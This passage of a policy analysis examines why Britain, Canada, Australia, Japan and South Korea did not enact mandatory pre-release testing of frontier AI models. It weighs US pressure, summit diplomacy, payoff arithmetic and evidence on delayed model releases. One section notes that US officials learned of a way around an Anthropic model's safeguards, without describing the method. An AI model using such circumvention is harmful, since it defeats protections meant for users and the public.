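The clause therefore can't explain much. Japan's 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States has a nearly identical one, but Australia's and South Korea's trade agreements with Washington are older and have no such clause, and Britain has no free trade agreement with the United States. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting a clause of this kind in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave room for regulating technology at home. A president willing to impose tariffs unilaterally also doesn't need to prove that a country has breached a treaty.

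### Which came first?

For the threats to have changed a government's plans, they must have come before the change, or the government must have seen them coming.

| Date | In Washington | In the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Trump wins the election; threatens Canada with a 25% tariff over migration and drugs | Britain promises to legislate within a year |
| December 2024 | | Japan's expert group publishes a draft favouring existing law; Korea passes its Act; Britain misses its target for publishing a bill |
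| January 2025 | Trump takes office and signs his first AI order | AIDA lapses two weeks before he takes office |
| February 2025 | "Extortion" memorandum | Japan's group confirms its advice; newspapers report the British delay |
| May 2025 | | Japan passes the AI Promotion Act |
| June 2025 | Trump breaks off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax | Canada decides not to revive AIDA as it stood, and later in the month withdraws the tax; Britain delays its bill again |
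| August 2025 | Threat of tariffs and chip restrictions | Australia's Productivity Commission advises pausing the guardrails |
| September to November 2025 | Technology deals with Britain, Japan and Korea | |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Australia drops the guardrails |
| January 2026 | | Korea's Act takes effect |
| June 2026 | Order on voluntary testing before release | |
| November 2026 | | Australia promises mandatory safeguards |
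| December 2026 | | Britain rejects mandatory testing |

The question is easiest to answer for Japan, because its experts proposed relying on existing law before Trump took office. They may have guessed that American policy would change, but their reasoning fit Japan's long preference for guidelines.

In Canada, Trump's tariff threat of November 2024 helped to end the AI bill, AIDA, although the threat was about the border and nobody in Washington was trying to stop the bill. The threat set off a dispute in the Canadian government about how to respond. Chrystia Freeland, the finance minister, resigned over it in December, and Justin Trudeau announced his own resignation three weeks later. The prorogation of Parliament that followed ended AIDA. When Evan Solomon later declined to revive the bill as it stood, he worried that Canada could achieve little alone, not that the United States would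 punish it.

Australia's timing fits the pressure argument better, because the government dropped its guardrails just over three months after Trump's August threat. But the Productivity Commission had recommended a pause for economic reasons some weeks before the threat. And on 10 December 2025, eight days after publishing the plan that replaced the guardrails, Australia began enforcing its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The ban carries fines of up to A$49.5 million and falls mainly on American companies, so a government too afraid of Washington to regulate AI is unlikely to have gone ahead with it.

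### The reports from Britain

Britain is the only one of the four countries with direct reporting on the motive. Labour sources told the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers were holding back the bill partly to align themselves with the new US administration.

There are good reasons to believe the sources. Britain was negotiating a trade deal with Trump, which it reached that May, and had a strong incentive to avoid new disputes. Delaying an unpublished bill was an easy way to avoid one, because ministers did not have to repeal anything or explain themselves to Parliament and could still introduce the bill later.

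But the sources were unnamed, and they described only a wish to align with the United States. Ministers may have feared retaliation, or they may have wanted to see what the Americans would do so that companies wouldn't face two incompatible sets of rules. Only fear of retaliation would support the argument about threats. The bill also fell behind schedule after Trump won the election but before he took office.

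Britain also kept measures that Washington had attacked by name, which is evidence against the idea that it feared retaliation. Trump's memorandum ordered a decision on Britain's digital services tax and an investigation of British rules that affect content moderation. Britain kept both the tax and its Online Safety Act in the trade deal of May 2025. Perhaps ministers were willing to defend existing laws but not to start a new dispute. That would still be a response to pressure, and it is the best version of the argument that American pressure stopped a British law. It explains the delay in early 2025 well, but it is a weaker explanation of the later decision to combine AI safety with copyright, since American developers were also fighting over copyright.

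### A threat that worked

Canada's digital services tax is a useful case because the facts are undisputed. It charged large companies 3% on annual revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million. Parliament enacted it in June 2024, and the first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. American companies expected to owe about US$2 billion.

On 27 June Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax and said he would set a new tariff within a week. On 29 June Canada announced that it would rescind the tax so that talks could resume.

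Trump named one measure, set a deadline, and threatened Canada, which sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. Canada gave way in two days and publicly cited the talks as its reason. No comparable demand, deadline or public explanation exists for an AI testing duty in any of the four countries.

This doesn't prove that there was no pressure over AI. A government can drop a bill because it expects a threat that nobody has made yet, and other governments had seen Canada withdraw its tax under US pressure. But they had also seen that giving way might not gain them much. Trump raised his tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35% on 1 August, a month after Canada withdrew the tax.

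### Would the laws have passed otherwise?

A government that held back because of Washington might still have failed to legislate without that pressure. Canada's AIDA was stuck in committee with an election due by October 2025, Japan had no bill, and in Australia both business groups and the government's own economic advisers opposed the guardrails. Britain came closest to legislating, and without Trump it might well have introduced a testing duty in 2025.

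South Korea is the best available comparison, though imperfect. It depends on the United States for its defence and was negotiating over tariffs on its cars, so it had at least as much to lose as Australia. Yet it kept its AI law and did not delay the start date. A month after the law took effect, the Korean science minister and Kratsios agreed to set up a working group to carry out their technology deal, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). So the Korean law, with its weak self-assessment duty and long grace period, did not noticeably harm relations with the United States. A law with an access duty and fines of 3% of turnover might have been received differently.

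### Washington begins testing models before release

For most of 2025, aligning with the United States seemed to mean not requiring AI testing by law. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the American AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to ExecutiveGov.

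But the centre carried on testing. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

That month the White House nearly went much further. A draft order would have set a mandatory review of 90 days before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. The review would have been stricter than anything Labour had promised. The Next Web reported that Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he thought the order could weaken America's lead.

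On 2 June he signed a milder version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* called it a shift for an administration that had favoured a light touch. The scheme works in stages:

- National security officials develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
- A developer can ask the government whether its model is above the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model".
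- If it is, the developer is asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Just Security adds that the order couldn't lawfully have imposed such a requirement, because it invokes no statute that would allow one.

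In practice companies had less choice than this suggests. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited this and a June directive that had cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model as proof that the voluntary scheme was really involuntary preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two episodes don't amount to a licensing system, but they would make developers hesitate to refuse the government early access.

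The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. It had still not published the framework in mid-October. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American centre, by then renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised questions about whether political staff could influence the tests.

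### What there is to align with now

A government can no longer say that Washington objects in principle to officials testing models before release. Some of the industry has changed its position too. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI strategy paper called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the American centre. If Britain held back in 2025 to match American policy, the same reasoning in 2026 would support at least some form of government testing.

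The American scheme, however, is voluntary on paper, so a British statute with penalties would go beyond it. The administration dropped a mandatory review for American companies and might resent another country imposing one on them. The February 2025 memorandum is still broad enough to justify retaliation.

Secrecy makes it difficult in any case for other countries to match their rules to American ones. British or Australian officials would need to know which capabilities the Americans test, where the threshold is and what happens to a model above it. The US government could share this privately with close allies, but a parliament can't easily debate a law that copies a classified benchmark.

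The US government may also want to be the only one that tests American models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review future frontier models. If those fears are right, Britain could align its policy fully with America's and still have no models to test. An access duty in British law would then require developers to hand over models while their own government discouraged it.

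## Did the turn to competitiveness at the Paris summit stop the laws?

Even without pressure from Washington, a government might not have wanted to regulate alone. Dozens of countries had made similar promises together at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which suggested that it would not have to. The third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, focused mostly on investment and adoption, so people often cite it to explain why the testing laws stalled.

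### What changed in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit with India as co-chair. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, came under "trust", one of five themes. The others were public-interest AI, work, innovation and global governance. In a briefing, the French president's office expected a strategy for making Europe attractive to AI developers and a coalition of companies from which international "champions" would emerge (Élysée, 2025). At the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion across Europe.

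The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also shows the change. The Bletchley Declaration had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and made testing part of their developers' responsibility. The Paris statement called for AI to be safe and trustworthy, but singled out the risk to the integrity of information. It praised the two earlier summits but only noted the companies' voluntary commitments. It had no passage on catastrophic harm or on testing frontier models, and gave more space to digital divides, jobs and energy use.

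The comparison is slightly unfair, because Bletchley was about frontier AI and Paris was about AI in general. The Seoul commitments still had some effect. They set the Paris summit as the deadline for companies to publish their safety frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so that February.

According to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement. The signatories included Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and China. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

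The Americans gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President Vance's speech made their attitude fairly clear. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he said, according to Reuters; he wanted to talk about opportunity. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and hoped for a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions, Dmitracova reported for CNN. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), wrote that the speech underscored a three-way rift over the technology's future. Vance did accept that there might be international rules, if they helped the industry grow.

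Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign was almost the opposite. The prime minister's spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. He also said he was not aware of the American reasons for refusing. Many people still suspected that Britain was siding with Washington, and it may have been.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, took this as a sign that other countries saw the need to "reframe the conversation". The new name suited the summit's turn to competitiveness, but the institute kept evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so the renaming is little evidence of a change in testing.

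The next summit, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, continued in the same direction, concentrating on access to the technology, skills and economic development. Almost ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration was voluntary and placed very few demands on frontier developers, which probably helps explain why Washington could accept it. Some companies separately committed to share data on how people use AI and to evaluate models in more languages. Evaluation in more languages is useful, but it is different from testing for dangerous capabilities such as writing malware.

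### Why one country's law might depend on another's

A summit statement can't repeal or block a bill, so anyone arguing that Paris stopped the laws has to explain how. The usual explanation is that summits help governments coordinate, because each can better guess what the others will do. Coordination matters because a testing duty puts a country at less of a disadvantage if other countries have one too, since companies then can't avoid it by favouring those countries.

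Suppose Britain and Canada are each considering a testing duty. A country that legislates gains 3 points from the reduction in risk. It loses 1 point if the other country also legislates, but 5 if it legislates alone, because companies then launch their models and build their offices in the other country first. These numbers are invented and don't show whether a lone regulator would really lose that much. Britain's result comes first in each cell below.

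| | Canada legislates | Canada does not |
|---|---|---|
| Britain legislates | 2, 2 | -2, 0 |
| Britain does not | 0, -2 | 0, 0 |

Both governments do best if both legislate, but neither wants to legislate alone, so each holds back if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Britain's choice then depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to Canada legislating. Britain can expect 2*p* - 2(1 - *p*), or 4*p* - 2, from legislating and zero from doing nothing, so it should legislate only if *p* is above one half. A summit at which everyone promises rules might raise *p* from 40% to 70%, and one at which the American vice president ridicules such rules might bring it back down. A government could therefore drop its bill even if nobody had changed their mind about its merits or threatened anyone.

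The table also leaves out that a developer usually sells much the same model everywhere, so if Britain forces it to find and fix a dangerous capability, Canadians are safer too. If Canada got the full 3 points of safety from Britain's law and lost nothing, it would do better to let Britain legislate alone. Britain would have the same incentive. Reassurance at a summit would not solve this, because each government would want to stay out even if it were certain that the other would legislate. They would need an agreement with consequences for breaking it, and none of the summits has produced one.

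### What the dates allow

The Paris summit in February 2025 came too late to cause the outcome in South Korea, the one country that legislated, or in Canada, the one that had a government bill in Parliament. South Korea passed its Act in December 2024, and Canada's AIDA lapsed on 6 January 2025.

Evan Solomon's later reason for not reviving AIDA, that Canada could achieve little alone, fits the coordination argument. But he could have reached that conclusion without the Paris summit, because Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order three weeks before it.

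On 4 February, six days before the summit opened, Japan's experts gave their final advice, which was to rely on existing law. The Cabinet approved a bill that took the same approach at the end of the month. At most, the summit can explain why nobody abroad urged Japan to reconsider.

Britain's bill was already late when the summit opened, and the government had begun its turn towards growth. On 13 January, Keir Starmer had adopted a plan to speed up the building of data centres and the use of AI in public services. The summit might have lengthened the delay, and it certainly made it less embarrassing, since Britain, which had started the safety summits, was no longer out of step. But Peter Kyle said in June that he would introduce a bill, so the summit had not persuaded the government to abandon it.

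Australia is the best case for the argument that the Paris summit stopped the laws, because it had wanted its rules to match those of similar countries and it withdrew the guardrails ten months after the summit. But by then, setbacks to AI regulation in Canada, Britain and the United States gave Australian officials much better evidence of what other governments would do than the Paris communiqué did.

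A more basic problem with the coordination argument is that the EU already had a self-assessment duty in law, so the other player in the table had already legislated. A British or Australian duty would not have been the only one. Companies that wanted to sell in Europe had to assess their models anyway, and could have sent much the same documents to London. The argument holds only if the countries that matter are the United States and China. In that case, summit promises among the other countries were never going to be enough.

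### Agreement first

British ministers have gradually turned the same reasoning into a policy of settling the rules internationally before legislating. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said other countries were extremely interested in the UK institute's work after it had evaluated Anthropic's Mythos. Britain planned to publish best practice for model evaluation that July. Kendall added that this should not weaken the relationship with the United States, whose five largest cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

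Pooling expertise is a sensible response to that imbalance. One country with a hundred evaluators can't offer a developer much, but ten countries with a common test can offer to replace ten sets of paperwork with one. But the EU Act already bound France and Germany, so Britain would have needed to pass a law to have a common legal regime with them.

By September, Finland and Norway had launched a more ambitious declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asked for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks, and suggested exploring a new international institution. Mark Carney and Anthony Albanese signed it. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reports that Britain did not.

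Under the call, companies are to include testing in their safety protocols, but nothing in the text commits signatories to making them do so. In Canada, for example, Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, and Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon pointed to its chatbot rules and a C$150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, but did not mention a duty to test frontier models.

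Macron held another meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026, and its declaration brought back much of what the 2025 statement had left out. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and includes a promise of a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration was too weak. That seems right for developers, who need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

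| Country | Paris statement, February 2025 | Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 (launch list) | Paris declaration, November 2026 | Testing duty in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Refused | Not listed | Signed | None |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
| Australia | Signed | Signed | Not listed | None |
| Japan | Signed | Not listed | Signed | None |
| South Korea | Signed | Not listed | Not listed | Self-assessment duty |

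Whether a country signed the three texts has been a poor guide to whether it legislated. Canada signed all three and has no testing duty, while South Korea has one but signed neither of the texts about frontier risk. A government shouldn't rely much on the lists of signatories to judge whether others will share the burden of a law.

The autumn of 2026 was also a rough test of the Paris explanation, because safety had returned to the international agenda. If countries legislated according to the mood of international meetings, they should have revived the laws. Albanese promised mandatory safeguards seven weeks after signing the Finnish-Norwegian call, but his government was responding to an attack on a Medicare website. Britain signed the Paris declaration in November and ruled out mandatory testing less than a month later.

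### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham's plan for reaching international agreement first is the Manchester Compact, a proposed deal among the G20 group of major economies based on his four principles. All five middle powers belong to the G20, as do the United States and China. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) announced that the leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says the UK institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

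Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. The case for this order is reasonable. The same model is on sale in every G20 country, and a standard that included the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers. Britain would also avoid writing a law and having to rewrite it a year later to match everyone else's.

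But the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce what it agrees. At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising Politico's reporting, lists China's ambitions, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as further obstacles. Breese had reported in October that the British government was itself struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. It can hardly negotiate a standard for twenty economies until it settles those questions.

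The timetable is the most serious problem. If the G20 agreed the compact on schedule and Parliament then took a year to pass a law, a British testing duty could not begin before the end of 2028, more than four years after Labour promised one. According to the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham told MPs that the decisive choices would have to be made in this period, and that reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 had exceeded the total for the previous six months. He also accepted, as Business Quarter noted, that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the summit, which is hard to reconcile with the view that legislation should wait.

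### Law first

In its November report, Liam Byrne's Commons committee proposed an international convention and domestic duties on developers as parts of one shared regime. On this view, a country can pursue both, and passing a law may be the best way to get an international agreement.

The payoff table supports this up to a point. If Britain legislates first and Canada can see that it has, Canada gets 2 points for following and zero for staying out, so it follows. Britain loses 2 points a year while it waits and gains 2 a year afterward. If Canada took one year to follow, Britain would break even at the end of the second year. A statute is also far more convincing than a signature, because passing one takes parliamentary time and annoys some companies. The argument fails if Canada would rather benefit from British testing without passing its own law.

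Governments copy each other's drafts. Australia borrowed a definition from Canada's amendments, and California and South Korea took their compute threshold from Biden's executive order, all without first negotiating a common text. Early laws can still lock in differences, such as the gap between the EU's threshold and South Korea's, but governments with different thresholds at least have something specific to reconcile.

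The November 2026 declaration promises strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Britain, Canada and Japan have no binding standards of this kind for frontier models, so for now the promise has little to apply to there. The declaration therefore strengthens the case for domestic law, perhaps more than its signatories intended, because ministers who wait for an international agreement before legislating may find that it depends on their own laws.

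Parliament could also address the fear of acting alone. British Acts often let ministers decide when particular sections take effect. An AI Act could create the testing duty now but provide that it starts only once a few named partners, such as the EU, Canada and Australia, have equivalent duties in force. Britain would avoid the disadvantages of going first, and the other governments would know what it would do if they adopted such duties.

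## Would a testing duty cost a country investment or access to models?

British ministers have linked regulating alone to two risks, lost investment and lost access to models. In February 2025 they reportedly feared that a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, and Jonathan Reynolds has since warned that Britain could lose frontier models. Politicians tend to treat these as one risk, but they depend on different company decisions. A developer could open a laboratory in London and still launch its models there late, or sell every model in Australia without employing anyone in the country.

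The investment argument assumes that companies choose where to put laboratories and data centres partly according to local testing rules, and that the investment lost would be worth more than the safety gained. The first assumption is weaker because a testing duty normally applies where a company offers its model, as it does under the EU and Korean laws. A company that moved its laboratory from London to Texas would still have to meet a British testing duty to offer its model in Britain. Location would matter more if the law covered models that a company uses only internally, or if investors took a testing duty as a sign of stricter rules to come.

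"Access" here means that people and businesses can use a model, which is separate from the access government testers need. The argument that a testing duty would reduce access assumes that the duty makes a launch slower, more expensive or legally riskier, and that the company would rather hold the model back than accept this. The argument justifies dropping a law only if the country would also lose more by waiting for the model than it would gain from the test.

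### How often companies have held models back

The best evidence on access is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records when each model reached Europe. The companies released 11% of the models later in the EU than in the United States or withheld them there, and did the same with 7% in Britain.

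That makes 68 cases, apparently counting EU and British ones separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each, and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

The regulation that delayed models was mostly data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that any other law, including the EU's AI Act, had delayed a model.

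Britain kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in its own law after leaving the bloc, yet it had fewer delays to model releases. GovAI attributes this to the EU enforcing the rules more aggressively and being slow to explain how they apply to language models. Meta's decisions in 2024 fit that explanation. It said it would withhold a new Llama model that could handle images, sound and text from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. But it planned to release the model in Britain, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Companies may therefore care more about being able to predict what a regulator will accept than about what the law requires. If so, a testing duty with a fixed deadline and published criteria would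 be much less likely to delay models than a vague one.

Delays seldom kept the best models out of Britain or the EU. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build products on the model as soon as American ones could. Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

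The problem has also shrunk. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, although they offered some models, including Mythos, only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests this is because the companies had grown into commercial businesses with proper compliance staff and regulators had made the data protection rules clearer.

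These figures can't show how companies would respond to a testing duty enforced by a regulator. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they covered only the last ten months of an eight-year dataset, and the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Until then, a company could launch in Europe without much risk, even with sparse documentation. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later. Neither the EU nor Britain had a release condition, so the study provides little evidence about that form of duty, which would cause the most delay.

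Public sources are also an imperfect guide to companies' motives. A company that isn't ready to launch may blame a regulator, and one negotiating with a regulator may not want to give a reason. The study's percentages count minor and flagship models equally and don't measure what users lost by waiting.

Even so, John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, sensibly said that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design AI rules, according to Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*. The study gives ministers a reason to design a testing duty carefully, but much less reason to think that a country with one would go without frontier models.

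### When Washington cut off the models

The most dramatic loss of access so far came from the US government, not from foreign regulation. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

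Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in America's use of export controls on frontier AI.

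Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The UK institute had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but British users still lost access to the model.

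The episode mostly weakens the fear that a testing duty would make a country lose access to models. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan had no testing duty, yet they lost access to the models on the same day as South Korea and the EU, which had one. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

A minister could also draw the opposite lesson, that a testing duty on American companies might annoy the US government and put the country's access to models at risk. RUSI observed that the directive showed users in allied countries could lose a frontier model overnight if the US government chose. Cutting off a single country would be easier than carrying out the June order, because companies can block users by location far more easily than by nationality.

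But this fear is about what the American government might do, not about companies' launch decisions. It would justify dropping a testing law only if Washington were willing to use export controls to punish countries for testing. The June directive concerned a suspected security flaw, and it hurt American customers and an American company as much as it hurt foreigners. No one in the administration has publicly threatened to withhold models from a country because it tests them.

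Dependence on American models is still a real problem, but governments can address it directly without giving up testing. For example, they can keep contracts with several suppliers or make sure that hospitals and banks can switch to an open model that runs on local machines. RUSI expects the directive to encourage countries to build their own models, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

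### The price of a two-week wait

Whether a company would hold back a model depends partly on money. Suppose a new model would earn £2 million a day in Britain, and a British law requires a test that costs the developer £1 million and delays the launch by 14 days. With £28 million in lost sales, the duty would cost the developer £29 million, or about 4% of the £730 million the model would earn in a full year. Refusing to launch would mean giving up £730 million to save £29 million.

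The real cost might well be lower, because many customers would keep paying for the developer's previous model during the wait, and the developer could have the new model tested while it finished preparing the launch. But if rivals overtook the new model after six months, the developer would have only half as long to recover the cost, which would then be about 8% of what the model earned.

The result changes much more if the assumptions about the market change.

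| Case | Cost of the duty | First-year British revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait in a market worth £2 million a day | £29 million | £730 million | 4% |
| Same market, but the test ends before the planned launch date | £1 million | £730 million | 0.1% |
| 14-day wait in a market worth £20,000 a day | £1.28 million | £7.3 million | 18% |
| 14-day wait that also holds up a worldwide launch worth £60 million a day | £841 million | £730 million | 115% |

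In a small market, most of the duty's cost is the test itself, which costs the same however few customers there are. With revenue of £20,000 a day, launching would still be profitable, though a developer with a busy legal department might launch there last. Below about £2,850 a day, the duty would cost more than the first year's revenue, and the developer would do better not to launch. Frontier models earn far more than that in all five middle powers. A specialised model from a small company might not, which is a good reason to exempt such models or to accept tests done elsewhere.

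Ministers should worry about the case where a test delays the worldwide launch, because the developer would lose more by waiting for Britain than it would earn there in a year. It can usually avoid this by launching elsewhere first and in Britain two weeks later, which brings the cost back to 4% of its yearly British earnings. Splitting the launch is harder if the company publishes the model's weights, since people abroad can pass copies to users in Britain. It would be impossible if British law forbade release anywhere before the British test, so a sensible law would apply only to release in Britain.

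If ten other countries copied Britain's rule and ran their own tests at the same time, the developer would pay for eleven tests, but launching in Britain would be worth as much as before. The developer would be more tempted to boycott Britain as a warning to other countries. A year's boycott would cost it a net £701 million, so it would have to prevent about 25 laws as costly as Britain's to come out ahead. If the eleven countries accepted one another's results, a single £1 million test would open all their markets, and a developer that refused to take it would lose all eleven.

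This example leaves out legal risk, which could easily matter more than the wait. A developer facing fines of 3% of its worldwide turnover might stay out of a profitable market if it couldn't tell what counted as a breach. The arithmetic also holds only if the test ends on time. If a regulator could extend a 14-day review indefinitely, developers couldn't calculate how much the delay would cost them.

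### Threats and endorsements

Companies can easily threaten to leave a market, so governments should expect to hear more threats than companies carry out. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The EU passed the Act the next year, and OpenAI later signed the accompanying code of practice. Meta did keep its Llama model out of the EU, but because of data protection, not the AI Act.

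Companies have also asked for regulation. UKTN's *OpenAI ‘in favour’ of UK AI legislation, policy chief says* (2024) reports that OpenAI's head of UK policy said at the Labour Party conference in September 2024 that the company favoured British legislation, including rules to encourage safety. When ministers delayed the bill a few months later, they could not cite public opposition from the best-known developer.

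By 2026 OpenAI was asking for more specific rules, mostly in the United States. In August it asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's frontier AI law (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI's proposals included compulsory pre-deployment evaluations of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. If a model had to pass these evaluations, they would be a condition of release.

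In a June statement, made during its dispute with Washington, Anthropic objected to how the government had acted but likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. As far as anyone outside government knows, Labour's planned access duty contained no power to block deployments.

There are reasons to discount these endorsements. The Next Web pointed out that well-resourced frontier developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, and that the company had originally opposed the California law it now wanted to toughen. A £1 million test would be a trivial expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a small rival, so a large developer could gain from a rule that everyone must follow.

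The motive hardly matters for access, though, because a company that expects to benefit from a testing duty has no reason to leave a country over it. It matters more that most of these statements are about American law. A developer could sincerely want one test in Washington and still resent five more in London, Ottawa, Canberra, Tokyo and Seoul, particularly if each government required different documents or a copy of the model's weights. Ministers could find out by publishing a draft of the duty and asking the companies what they would do.

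### Evidence on investment

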